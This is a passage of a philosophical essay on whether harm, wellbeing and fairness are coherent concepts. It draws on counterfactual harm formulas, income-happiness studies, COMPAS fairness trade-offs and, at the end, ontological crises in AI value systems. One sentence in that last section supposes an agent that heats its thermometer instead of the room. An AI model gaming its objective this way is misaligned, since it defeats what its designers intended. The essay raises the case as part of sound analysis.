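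Feit adds that a group made up of harmful groups is itself harmful, because he wants to say that three shots together harm someone whom any two would have killed. Carlson and colleagues object with the case of a man who takes two pills for a terrible headache. Either pill alone would have cured it. Taking both also cures it but gives him heartburn. Suppose his wellbeing is 2 with the headache, 10 after one pill and 8 after both.

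- Without the first pill he would have been at 10, not 8, so taking it harmed him. The same is true of the second pill. By Feit's rule, taking both harmed him.
- Without either pill he would have been at 2. If benefit is simply the reverse of harm, taking both benefited him.

Nothing can be both harmful and beneficial to the same person on the whole, so Carlson and colleagues reject Feit's account.

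### Causing a bad state

X's bullet plainly caused Z's death, whatever Y would have done. Some philosophers therefore define harming people as causing them to be in a bad state. They then have to say which states are bad, and Johansson and Risberg find counterexamples to each of the main answers:

- **A state that is bad in itself, such as pain.** Killing someone painlessly causes no such state, so it would be harmless.
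- **A state that is worse than the person's earlier one.** A mother gives a drug to a child who is recovering from an illness, and some of his symptoms become permanent. He is no worse off than before, but she has harmed him.
- **A state without which the person would be better off.** Batman gives Robin very good golf clubs, and would otherwise have given him even better ones. Robin would be better off if he were not in the state of having merely very good clubs, so this generous present would harm him.

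In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh defines a harm as either a loss of wellbeing or the presence of something bad for a person. The child's permanent symptoms would count as the second kind. Philosophers keep proposing other definitions and raising objections to them. In *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, Risberg and Johansson (2025) argue that a recent proposal by Daniel Immerman fails when someone does several things at once.

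### Bradley's proposal

Bradley thinks a good definition of harm should fit people's clear judgements and identify something that all harms have in common. He finds no definition that does both, so he calls the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble". He also suspects that people are more likely to call an act harmful if they already think it wrong.

He accepts that people have reasons to avoid the things we call harms, but he thinks philosophers should state those reasons with more precise concepts. They could say, for example, that an act caused pain, or that it left someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. So although he compares harm to phlogiston, his proposal is closer to how psychiatrists split hysteria into narrower diagnoses.

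Johansson and Risberg reply that a good definition was already available: to harm people is to affect their wellbeing adversely. X's shot did this to Z, just as a stock market crash damages an economy even if another disaster would otherwise have done as much damage. They also doubt that a concept is defective because it covers varied cases. "Murder" covers both poisoning people and pushing them out of aeroplanes, and it is useful because it picks out what these acts have in common. If disapproval does distort judgements about harm, philosophers have a good reason to discount judgements that don't fit a proposed definition, which makes a definition easier to find.

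They admit that their definition is less informative than its rivals, and doubt that there is a neat account of what it is to affect something adversely. This is less of a threat to the concept's survival than Bradley supposes, since biologists use the concept of life without an agreed definition, but it is a bigger problem for anyone who has to decide a disputed case. *Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm* (2025) examines several other reasons for scepticism, including the claim that harm has no moral significance, and finds none convincing.

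### Harm in causal models

Computer scientists who want automated systems to avoid harm need a definition precise enough to calculate with. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turn the counterfactual account into a formula. They compare what someone did with a default action, which the user of the formula chooses. When every outcome falls into a separate category, the harm is

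h = Σ P(y*) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y)),

where y is the actual outcome and U measures how good an outcome is for the person affected. The sum runs over every outcome y* that might have followed the default action, and P(y*) is its probability, given what actually happened. Outcomes no better than the actual one add nothing.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. The other cures 80% and kills 20%. For every hundred patients:

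1. With the first treatment, 60 are cured. Of the other 40, half recover anyway, so 80 survive.
2. With the second treatment, 80 also survive.
3. Everyone who dies after the first treatment would have died without it, so it harms nobody.
4. Of the 20 whom the second treatment kills, 10 would have recovered untreated. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the expected harm is 0.1 per patient.

Survival rates alone cannot distinguish the two treatments, but the formula can.

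Richens and colleagues treat not giving the golf clubs as the default action, so keeping them does no harm. If a customer has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, so a shop assistant who refuses does harm. They also discuss a thief, Alice, who steals Bob's clubs just before another thief, Eve, would have done so. Eve in fact stole nothing, and they hold that fixed when they ask what would have happened if Alice had not robbed Bob. Bob would have kept his clubs, so Alice harmed him.

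In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) use a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. On their definition, an event harms someone if

1. the outcome is worse for that person than the default level, and
2. the event, rather than some alternative to it, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

In their version of the two killers, a heart attack kills Batman a millisecond before a cannonball hits him. When they test for causation, they may hold some actual facts fixed. One such fact is that the cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If they hold that fixed and remove the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack harmed him. Robin is not below the default level without golf clubs, so Batman does not harm him by keeping the clubs.

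Not tipping a waiter has the same causal structure as keeping the golf clubs. Beckers and colleagues think it harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. They regard it as an advantage that the default can vary in this way, because people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a suffering patient by performing euthanasia may simply be using different defaults.

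Two cases from Richens and colleagues show how much the formulas leave to the user. In the first, Alice steals one dollar from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing two. In the second, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot rescue him, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. The two cases have the same causal structure, but most people would say Alice harmed Bob only in the first. Richens and colleagues get this result by ignoring Alice's effect on Eve's actions in the first case and including it in the second. They say the two cases raise different questions about harm. Bradley could reply that people choose the question after deciding whether Alice did wrong.

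The choice of a default can also hide a moral judgement, since a slaveholder could set a very low default for slaves. Anyone who objects to it has to argue about what people are entitled to expect from one another, which is partly a question of fairness.

Alastair Norcross has argued that there is no fact about whether an act is harmful, only about whether it is worse for someone than a particular alternative. On this view, harm, like the motion of Finlay's ships, depends on what one measures it against. *Some Acts Really Harm* argues that moral theorists can still classify some acts as harmful without naming an alternative. In ordinary cases the choice of alternative hardly matters. For example, a broken leg is worse than nearly any alternative a speaker is likely to have in mind.

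### A widening extension

The range of things the word "harm" applies to may be changing without any new theory of what harm is. In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that six concepts related to harm had expanded within psychology: abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. In the 1970s, for example, researchers used "bullying" for repeated, intentional aggression by children against weaker children. They later applied it to adults at work, and sometimes to behaviour that was neither repeated nor clearly intentional. Haslam calls this expansion to new kinds of event and to milder ones "concept creep".

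He drew mainly on how psychologists define and use these six terms, which is only indirect evidence of how everyone else uses "harm". The change may also be partly an improvement, if earlier researchers overlooked people who were suffering.

*Broadened Concepts of Harm Appear Less Serious* (Dakin, McGrath and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 1,819 Americans. Some participants learned about marginal examples of workplace bullying, trauma or sexual harassment, while others learned about severe ones. The researchers expected the first group to take the harm less seriously, and the title suggests they found this. If the effect is general, people could come to see harm as somewhat less important simply because they apply the concept to more things.

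### Three theories of wellbeing

Most accounts of harm refer to wellbeing without saying what it is. In 1984 Derek Parfit sorted theories of wellbeing into three kinds that philosophers still use. Applying them to a case described by Shelly Kagan shows how they differ. A businessman dies content, believing that his family loves him and his firm is thriving. In fact his wife was unfaithful, his children only pretended to love him, and his partner was embezzling the firm's money.

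| Theory | What is good for a person | Did the deception make the businessman's life worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Pleasure and the absence of pain | No, because he never felt any worse |
| Desire theory | Getting what the person wants | Yes, because he wanted to be loved, not just to believe it |
| Objective list theory | Things such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, whether or not the person wants them | Yes, because he lacked several of them |

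If the businessman had wanted only to feel loved, a desire theorist would agree with the hedonist.

On the counterfactual account, whether his family and partner harmed him depends on which theory of wellbeing is right. Facts about his brain or the firm's accounts would not settle this, because a hedonist and an objective list theorist could agree on all those facts and still disagree about whether he was harmed.

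### Whether anyone needs a single concept

Anna Alexandrova, a philosopher of science, doubts that researchers have to settle on one theory of wellbeing. In her 2017 book *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being*, she argues that different sciences rightly use different concepts of it. Researchers who study children have to consider how a child's abilities are developing as well as how happy the child is now. A doctor who compares treatments for a chronic illness may need to know whether patients can dress themselves and see friends. Neither the researchers nor the doctor need a theory of what makes a whole life go well.

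Everyday speech varies in a similar way. If a stranger helps someone up after a fall and asks whether they are all right, they can truthfully say "yes" if they are unhurt, even if they are going through a miserable divorce. An old friend who asked the same question over dinner would be asking about more than physical injury.

A critic can object that a government may have to choose between spending on children and on the chronically ill. If "wellbeing" means something different in each field, the government cannot simply compare the figures from one with those from the other. Alexandrova's view explains why researchers in separate fields do not need a common measure, but it is less helpful to an official who has to compare their results.

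T. M. Scanlon raised a different doubt in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), arguing that people rarely need the concept of wellbeing when making decisions about their own lives. A woman who wants to write a good history book has reasons that come from the value of history. She doesn't need to ask whether finishing the book would improve her wellbeing, or decide exactly which of her aims count as part of her wellbeing. Scanlon accepted that the concept is more useful to someone acting on another's behalf, such as a parent.

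If he is right, people could drop the general concept from much of their own planning and lose little. They would still need concepts such as pain, friendship and success, so several narrower concepts would replace the general one, as Bradley proposes for harm.

### Income, feelings and life evaluation

Social scientists have measured wellbeing in two ways, looking for grounds to split the concept as investigators split hotness. They ask people to evaluate their lives as a whole or to report how they feel from day to day.

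Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton compared life evaluation with daily feeling in 2010, using more than 450,000 responses to a daily survey of Americans. To measure life evaluation, interviewers asked people to place themselves on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best. To measure daily feeling, they asked whether people had felt a lot of enjoyment, worry, sadness or other emotions the day before. Life evaluation kept rising with income, but daily feeling stopped improving at about $75,000 a year.

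Matthew Killingsworth found no such plateau. In *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021), he used over one million reports from Americans whose phones prompted them during the day to say how they felt at that moment. Average happiness rose in proportion to the logarithm of income, as steeply above $80,000 as below it. Each doubling of income went with the same gain, so the gap in happiness between incomes of $40,000 and $80,000 was about as large as the gap between $80,000 and $160,000.

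The two men then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as mediator. In *Income and Emotional Well-Being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) report finding the plateau only among the least happy 20%. According to Knowledge at Wharton, happiness in this group rises with income up to $100,000 and then levels off. Among people of middling happiness it rises steadily, and among the happiest it rises faster above $100,000.

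Killingsworth and colleagues also explain why the 2010 study missed this. Most people had said yes to its questions about good feelings and no to those about bad ones, so the questions in effect measured unhappiness and could not distinguish contented people from delighted ones.

The 2010 result used to be the best-known evidence that wellbeing divides into two, but it is now much weaker evidence because both measures rise with income for most people. Kahneman and Deaton's other findings support the division better. Education was more closely related to how people evaluated their lives, while loneliness and caring for a sick relative were more closely related to how they felt. These findings don't show which measure captures real wellbeing, and on Lewis's later view both may.

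### Pain that people do not mind

Hedonists think pain is bad for everyone, and other theories of wellbeing usually imply that it is bad too. But pain seems to have parts that can occur separately. People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition that usually follows brain damage, say that a pinprick or a burn hurts but do not seem to mind. Some smile or laugh when tested and don't try to pull away.

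A person can also find a stimulus unpleasant without being able to say what it feels like. In 1999 Markus Ploner and colleagues described a man whose stroke had damaged the part of the brain that registers touch on one side of the body. When they heated the skin of his affected hand with a laser, he could not say what kind of sensation it was, and could only place it somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder. But he found it clearly unpleasant and wanted it to stop.

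Experimenters can produce a milder separation in healthy people. In 1997 Pierre Rainville and colleagues hypnotised volunteers and put their hands in painfully hot water. Suggestions that the water would feel more or less unpleasant changed how much the pain bothered them, but their ratings of its intensity stayed about the same.

These results suggest that "pain" covers both a sensation and a dislike of it, which nearly always occur together. The International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as an unpleasant experience, so by its definition people with asymbolia are not in pain, although they say they are. The philosopher Colin Klein notes that some of these patients also fail to react to other threats, and argues instead that they have stopped caring about their bodies. If so, their pain may be ordinary, and asymbolia is poor evidence that pain itself has two parts. Klein's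 explanation is harder to apply to Rainville's volunteers.

Jennifer Corns goes further than splitting pain in two. She argues that so many mechanisms combine in so many ways to produce pains that scientists should not expect useful generalisations about pain as such, and should study and treat the particular mechanisms instead. She accepts that pains exist and thinks people should keep using the word in everyday life. Griffiths makes a similar proposal for emotion.

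Tudor Baetu has replied that pain is what medical researchers are trying to explain, not something they posit to explain something else, and that finding many mechanisms behind it is no reason to stop trying. This seems right about much clinical research, where researchers measure success by patients' reports. To test a new painkiller, they have to find out whether patients hurt less, whatever nerves the drug acts on. Corns can accept such reports and still deny that "pain" helps to predict which drug will work for which patient.

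The split matters more for ethics than the choice of word. People with asymbolia, like Street's drugged patients, are a problem for hedonists. Most hedonists would probably say that only the unpleasantness is bad, in which case "pain is bad" would be a slightly inaccurate summary of a claim about suffering.

### Life and hotness

We can now apply to both concepts the features that historians could check in advance.

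| Feature | Harm | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Observable instances | Yes, such as broken legs and burns | Partly, since misery is often visible but the businessman's misfortune was not |
| Role independent of any one theory | Yes, since supporters of rival definitions argue about the same cases | Yes, since hedonists and their critics both use it |
| Dispensable posit | Apparently, since translators would not require any one account of harm | Apparently, since they would not require any one theory of wellbeing |
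| Continuing use | Yes, in medicine, law and everyday life | Yes for parents, doctors and governments, but less clearly for people planning their own lives |

Neither harm nor wellbeing looks much like phlogiston on these features. Chemists could describe burning without mentioning phlogiston, but a person with a broken leg has something wrong with them no matter how philosophers describe it.

The concept of harm is most like the concept of life. In both cases, people agree about the central examples and keep using the concept, even though every definition has counterexamples. But harms have less in common with one another than living things do. Whether something counts as harm may also depend on what people owe each other. Whether a waiter who gets no tip has been harmed, for example, may depend on what customers owe waiters, while whether a virus is alive doesn't depend on what anyone owes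 it.

Wellbeing most resembles hotness before thermometers, when one word covered several quantities that usually rise and fall together. But the investigators who separated heat from temperature had instruments that did not depend on how anyone felt, and thermodynamics later explained how the two are related. Wellbeing researchers still rely mostly on what people say, and no theory specifies how much daily pleasure is worth one step up the ladder on which people rate their lives. Physicists also never had to choose between heat and temperature, because they use them to answer different questions. But if a dying man has always wanted to know the truth, and learning that his business has failed would make his last weeks unhappy, his daughter has to choose between his happiness and his wish to know.

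## Fairness

Some disputes about harm depend on fairness, such as whether a customer who leaves no tip has harmed the waiter. But people use several standards of fairness. They may call a division fair because everyone gets the same, because those who did more get more, because those in need come first, or because an impartial procedure produced it. These standards often lead to the same judgment, so people can use one word for all of them without noticing that they differ.

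### Four ways to divide £120

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla earn £120 for clearing a neighbour's garden. Ana worked six hours, Ben four and Carla two. Carla needs £70 for medicine and has no other money.

| Standard | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | £40 | £40 | £40 |
| Reward for contribution, at £10 an hour | £60 | £40 | £20 |
| Priority to need, with the rest shared equally | £25 | £25 | £70 |
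| Impartial procedure, such as drawing lots for the whole sum | £120 or nothing | £120 or nothing | £120 or nothing |

If they had all worked four hours and had the same needs, dividing the money equally, by contribution or by need would have given each of them £40. A lottery would have given each of them £40 on average.

Some of these standards can be divided further. If Ben cleared half the garden in his four hours, he should get £60 if pay is based on results, but only £40 if it is based on time.

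People often draw lots for things they can't divide. In *Children’s Inequity Aversion in Procedural Justice Context*, Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2017) had children spin a wheel to decide who got the larger of two rewards. The children could choose a wheel that gave both players an equal chance or one that favoured one player. Because one child always got more, only the procedure could be fair.

The linguist Wierzbicka (2006) argues that "fair" does not simply mean "equal". An only child can call a father strict but fair, even though the father has no other children to treat equally. If his rule is homework before television, fairness requires him to allow television once the homework is done.

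### The dispute over risk scores

American courts use a tool called COMPAS to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups.

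Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how both claims could be true. Her argument uses four quantities, which one can calculate for each group:

- **p**, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend.
- **FPR**, the false-positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but were labelled high-risk.
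- **FNR**, the false-negative rate, is the share of people who reoffend but were labelled low-risk.

They are related by the formula

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The people correctly labelled high-risk make up p(1 − FNR) of the group. Multiplying this share by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the share wrongly labelled high-risk. Dividing that by 1 − p, the share who do not reoffend, gives the false-positive rate.

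Now take two groups of 2,000 people, with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.3 in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| People who reoffend | 1,000 | 400 |
| Correctly labelled high-risk | 700 | 280 |
| Wrongly labelled high-risk | 175 | 70 |
| People who do not reoffend | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| False-positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |

A high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, but someone who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get one in group A as in group B. With a more accurate test for group A, a court could lower that group's false-positive rate to 4.4% and keep its false-negative rate at 30%. But then a high-risk label would be right 94% of the time in group A and only 80% in group B.

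In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If positive predictive values and false-negative rates were equal for the two groups, the false-positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. All three measures can't be equal across groups when reoffending rates differ and a method correctly flags some reoffenders but also flags some people who don't reoffend.

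Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores between 0 and 1. They considered three conditions:

1. In each group, a score means what it says, so 30% of people who score 0.3 reoffend.
2. People who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
3. People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

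Within a group, x is the average score of people who reoffend and y is the average score of people who do not. By condition 1, the group's average score equals its base rate p, so p = px + (1 − p)y. This rearranges to p(1 − x + y) = y. If x and y are the same in both groups, two different values of p can satisfy the equation only if y is 0 and x is 1. All three conditions can therefore hold only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. The proof does not depend on how the predictions are made, so it applies to a judge's estimates as much as to a computer's.

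The conflict can be small in practice. If the base rates in the example were 0.50 and 0.45, the false-positive rates would be 17.5% and 14.3%. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites a study of 18 real datasets in which many models came close to meeting conflicting criteria at the same time. The results also concern yes-or-no outcomes. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) states that a similar theorem for other outcomes, such as income, needs extra conditions.

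People may also change their behaviour in response to the rule. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that a designer can then meet the conflicting criteria at the same time, but only by giving people with the same label different rewards or penalties depending on their group, which many people would also call unfair.

### Do the criteria measure fairness?

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that most of these criteria are not requirements of fairness. He lists eleven proposed criteria and thinks that a perfectly fair method of prediction can violate all of them except perhaps calibration (condition 1 above).

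His argument involves predicting coin tosses. In a simplified version, 20 people in each of two rooms each hold a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. In room A, ten coins are marked 0.9 and ten 0.1. In room B, ten are marked 0.6 and ten 0.4. The best method predicts heads whenever the mark is above 0.5, regardless of the person's room. On average, half the coins in each room land heads. But of the coins that land tails, the method wrongly predicts heads for 10% in room A and 40% in room B. The coins in room B are harder to predict, and it is difficult to see how this wrongs anyone.

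Hedden accepts that unequal error rates can still be evidence of unfairness. He also distinguishes a prediction from the decisions people base on it, since someone can use a fair prediction unfairly.

*People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarises the reply that morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints. One relevant difference is that the mark on a coin gives its true chance of landing heads, while a defendant's arrest record depends partly on where the police patrol. The coin example seems to show that equal error rates are not always necessary for fairness, but it does not show that they are unimportant in court.

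Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose a more general principle, that people who are equal in the features that justify treating people differently should have the same prospects of benefit or harm from a decision. This helps explain the COMPAS dispute. If detention is justified by the fact that someone would really reoffend, everyone who would not reoffend should face the same chance of detention, which supports ProPublica's criterion. If a high estimated risk is enough to justify detention, the estimate should be equally reliable for everyone, which is closer to Northpointe's criterion. The two sides then disagree about which cases are alike, as Ana and Carla do when Ana mentions her hours and Carla her medicine.

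Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, argues that modified versions of the conflicting fairness criteria are compatible. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that no finite checklist can certify that a model is fair, because two groups may still differ in a way the list does not cover.

These results would show that nothing is fair only if a fair method had to satisfy every proposed criterion at once, and few people who use the word "fair" are committed to that. By Joyce's test, translators would be unlikely to refuse to translate a word as "fair" just because its speakers cared about equal error rates but had never heard of calibration. Some methods are also worse than others by every standard. If the neighbour gave the whole £120 to a rich cousin who had done no work, without consulting anyone, the payment would fail all four standards in the first table.

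### Evidence from different cultures

In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money with another, and if the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Players who cared only about money would accept any offer, so proposers would offer as little as possible. University students instead offer 40 to 45% on average, and they refuse offers of 20% about half the time.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies, usually for at least a day's wages (*‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective*). The societies' average offers ranged from about 25% to nearly 60% of the money. Among the Machiguenga of Peru, more than three quarters of offers were below 30%, but only one person refused. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea refused offers above half nearly as often as offers below half. No society behaved as pure self-interest predicts.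 Offers tended to be higher where people traded more in markets and gained more from cooperating. Later experiments in 15 populations also found more equal offers where people bought a larger share of their food.

Proposers may make high offers because they fear a refusal rather than because they believe in fairness. But the Orma, Hadza and Tsimane still gave away 20 to 32% on average when the other player could not refuse. Low offers are also ambiguous because, as Henrich points out, these games test how people treat strangers when cash is involved, not how generous they are to family and friends.

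Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. One child in each pair could accept a division of sweets or refuse it, which left both with nothing. In every society, children came to refuse divisions that gave them less than the other child. Older children in Canada, the United States and Uganda, but not in the other four countries, also tended to refuse divisions that gave them more.

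People may refuse to get less than others partly out of frustration. According to *The ontogeny of children's social emotions in response to (un)fairness*, people sometimes refuse a smaller reward even when refusing makes no difference to anyone else. Refusing to get more than others, which is the behaviour that varied, is better evidence of a concern for fairness.

A much larger study asked adults to judge other people's earnings. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Across the World*, surveyed more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Each participant decided whether to redistribute a bonus between two real workers. Some participants learned that the more productive worker had earned it, and others that a worker had won it by luck. Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice* reports that the bonus was $6 and gives rough worldwide shares for three views:

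- About 50% thought that the more productive worker should get more, but that luck did not justify a difference.
- About 30% favoured equal pay in both cases.
- Just under 20% accepted the difference in both cases.

People with the last view may still care about fairness, since a lottery that gives both workers the same chance is impartial. The experiment did not test whether people give priority to need.

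AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?* says that most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains from luck. But *Non-Meritocrats or Choice-Reluctant Meritocrats?* (Belguise, Huang and Mo, 2024) suggests that Chinese participants may be more reluctant to make an active choice in redistribution experiments. If so, leaving the money where it is does not show that they think the result is fair.

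### Whether other languages have a word for it

Wierzbicka argues that fairness is a concept distinctive to English speakers, tied to the idea of people cooperating under rules they all accept. She finds no exact equivalent of "fair" in Polish, French or German, and notes that German speakers borrowed the English word. The French word *juste* partly overlaps in meaning with "fair", but when Jean Piaget asked French-speaking children for examples of what was not *juste*, they mentioned lying and stealing as well as unequal pieces of cake.

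In one of Wierzbicka's examples, Ann, an Aboriginal Australian woman with a sick daughter, asks her friend Janet, the storekeeper's wife, to open the shop on a Saturday afternoon so that she can buy food. Janet refuses because everyone has to shop in the morning, but gives her some bread. Ann, who regards Janet as a sister, thinks she is not behaving like one. Wierzbicka concludes that Ann's culture lacks the concept of fairness. The story is weak evidence, because many English speakers would also think a sick child justified an exception.

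In Language Log's *No word for fair?*, the linguist Mark Liberman doubts that people lack the concept of fairness just because their language has no exact equivalent of "fair". He also finds "fair play" used figuratively in the fifteenth century, earlier than Wierzbicka's examples. Readers suggested the Slovenian *pošten* and the Swedish *rättvis* as close matches. But another Swedish reader pointed out that *rättvisa* also means justice, which made it hard to translate John Rawls's phrase "justice as fairness".

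Wierzbicka seems right that languages group these ideas differently, but the experiments suggest that the separate standards are more widespread than the English word "fair". Someone can object to getting a smaller share, or insist that a sick child comes first, without having one word that covers both.

### Heat, jade or planet

Fairness, like hotness, turned out to be several concepts once people defined it precisely. Physicists could keep both heat and temperature, but a court deciding whether to detain or release someone may have to choose between two standards of fairness.

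The standards of fairness can all be understood as ways of treating like cases alike, though they differ over what makes cases alike. They have more in common than the two minerals called jade, so jade is a worse comparison.

Fairness is most like the concept of a planet, because people have to choose a boundary that suits their purpose. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) says that the incompatibility results force practitioners to choose between ethical trade-offs according to the context. If a high-risk label leads to jail, a court has a strong reason to equalise false-positive rates, because a false positive takes away someone's freedom. If the label gives people access to help with housing or addiction, false negatives may matter more, because they leave out people who needed the help.

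The comparison with Pluto is limited because a defendant can lose years of freedom as a result of the standard a court adopts, whereas changing the definition of a planet has no effect on Pluto. A defendant can therefore ask whether the court's choice was fair, and the court cannot answer just by saying that the standard suits its purposes.

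## Changes of ontology in artificial agents

An artificial agent is in an ontological crisis when its new model of the world lacks the terms that define its goal. This is a harder problem than the one judges face when two standards of fairness conflict, because the judges can discuss which standard to use. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, a goal that depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent changes to a quantum model that may not include atoms, it can no longer work out which states of the world achieve its goal.

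Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever model it uses. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the programmers care about the outside world. An agent whose goal was a particular thermometer reading might heat the thermometer instead of the room.

### Translating a utility function

A utility function U gives each state in the old model a number that measures how desirable it is. De Blanc proposes a map φ from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. To evaluate a new state, the agent uses φ to find the corresponding old state and then looks up that state's utility, so the new utility function is U∘φ. If a new state corresponds to several old ones, φ gives each of them a probability, and the agent averages their utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

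To find φ, the agent also needs a map in the other direction, from old states to new ones. It looks for the two maps that best allow each model to imitate the other:

1. Take a state in the new model and translate it into the old model.
2. Use the old model to predict what a certain action will do.
3. Translate the result back into the new model.
4. Compare it with what the new model predicts for the same action.

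The agent does the same with the models reversed, and checks that the two models predict similar observations. The best maps minimize the total mismatch.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. A computer search found the map below. The last column shows what would happen with a different goal, in which the four old places were worth 0, 1, 2 and 3.

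| New place | Corresponding old place | Utility with de Blanc's goal | Utility with the other goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | About 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 | 3 |

The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. The new middle place is two steps from each end, but no place in the old corridor was equally far from both. Place 2 was nearer the left end and place 3 was nearer the right, so the map divides the new middle place about evenly between places 2 and 3.

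De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, and it would need too much computation for large models. He leaves open what to do if the agent gets new sensors or if the two models divide time into steps of different lengths.

The method also has no rule for rejecting a poor match. It works well when the two models nearly match, which is much like a smooth reduction. But if a goal referred to phlogiston, the search could still return the best map available, however bad. Somebody would have to decide how close a match must be, which is the problem Lewis found with his near-enough rule.

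### Rescuing warmth

De Blanc shows how an agent could carry a value over to a new model, but an agent also needs a reason to do so. Eliezer Yudkowsky offers one in *Rescuing the utility function*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI safety. He imagines people who value warmth for its own sake, so they want the world to be warm and not just to feel warm. They learn that warmth is the disordered motion of particles. Some might despair because there is "really no such thing as heat". Yudkowsky thinks they should conclude that they had heat all along and now know what it is made of, and that by default they should value the motion as they valued the warmth.

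His reason is that people's emotions attach to a simple, inborn picture of the world, in which warmth has no parts. Nobody should have expected physics to match that picture, so anyone who values only what is basic in physics is almost certain to be disappointed. He also points out that "there is no such thing as heat" assumes that only basic heat is worth caring about, which is a value judgement no experiment could establish. He would apply the same rule to happiness, which doesn't become worthless when we learn that it involves neurons firing.

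Caloric needs different treatment. Suppose someone had decided that caloric was what made warmth good, and then learned that there is no caloric. Yudkowsky recommends going back to the feeling about warmth they had before adopting the false theory, and attaching that feeling to the motion of particles. It would be absurd to attach it instead to the real thing most similar to caloric, perhaps electricity. He would give the same advice to someone who believed that goodness is whatever God commands and then lost their faith.

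However, going back can lose something valuable. Yudkowsky notes that Christian belief in souls that God created equal helped cause opposition to slavery. A person who discarded every moral principle that arose partly from a false belief might discard the principle that everyone has rights. Yudkowsky leaves open which principles people should keep.

Sometimes one thing that people value turns out to be two. If people had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as the same thing, then after learning that they differ, they could go on valuing both, or they might come to feel differently about one of them. Yudkowsky gives no general rule for choosing between these responses. This is a serious limitation for wellbeing and fairness, since each seem to cover different things under one name rather than a single quantity.

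Yudkowsky's claim is about what people and other agents should do, not what they will do. He admits that an agent that stopped caring about warmth would also be consistent, since it would have no wish to start caring again. He addresses his argument to people who are still confused and have not settled on either view. Most of them will probably prefer to keep their values, but an optimist needs evidence that value concepts do survive.

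### Values that may not translate

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about the foundations of ethics, doubts that there is any settled way to translate human values into a new ontology. Dai imagines a robot that collects loose change around its owner's house. Its goal refers to coins and other everyday objects. A prankster replaces the robot's model of the world with particle physics, and the robot crashes because its goal no longer applies to anything in the model.

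Dai thinks people seldom crash like this because they have never really made the change. They keep the everyday picture of themselves, other people and objects, and use physics only for particular calculations, so they never have to decide which movements of particles count as pain. This approach may stop working if people can copy or merge minds. For example, someone who believes in equal votes would have to decide whether a person with a thousand copies gets one vote or a thousand and one.

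Alignment Forum's *Ontological Crisis* gives loss of faith in God as a clear human example of such a crisis. Dai thinks this is at most a mild case, because a world of people and objects without God is still quite similar to one with him, but a world described only as particles contains nothing that looks like a person. Dai suggests that there may be no principled way to translate human values into such terms, and that nihilism deserves to be taken more seriously than it usually is.

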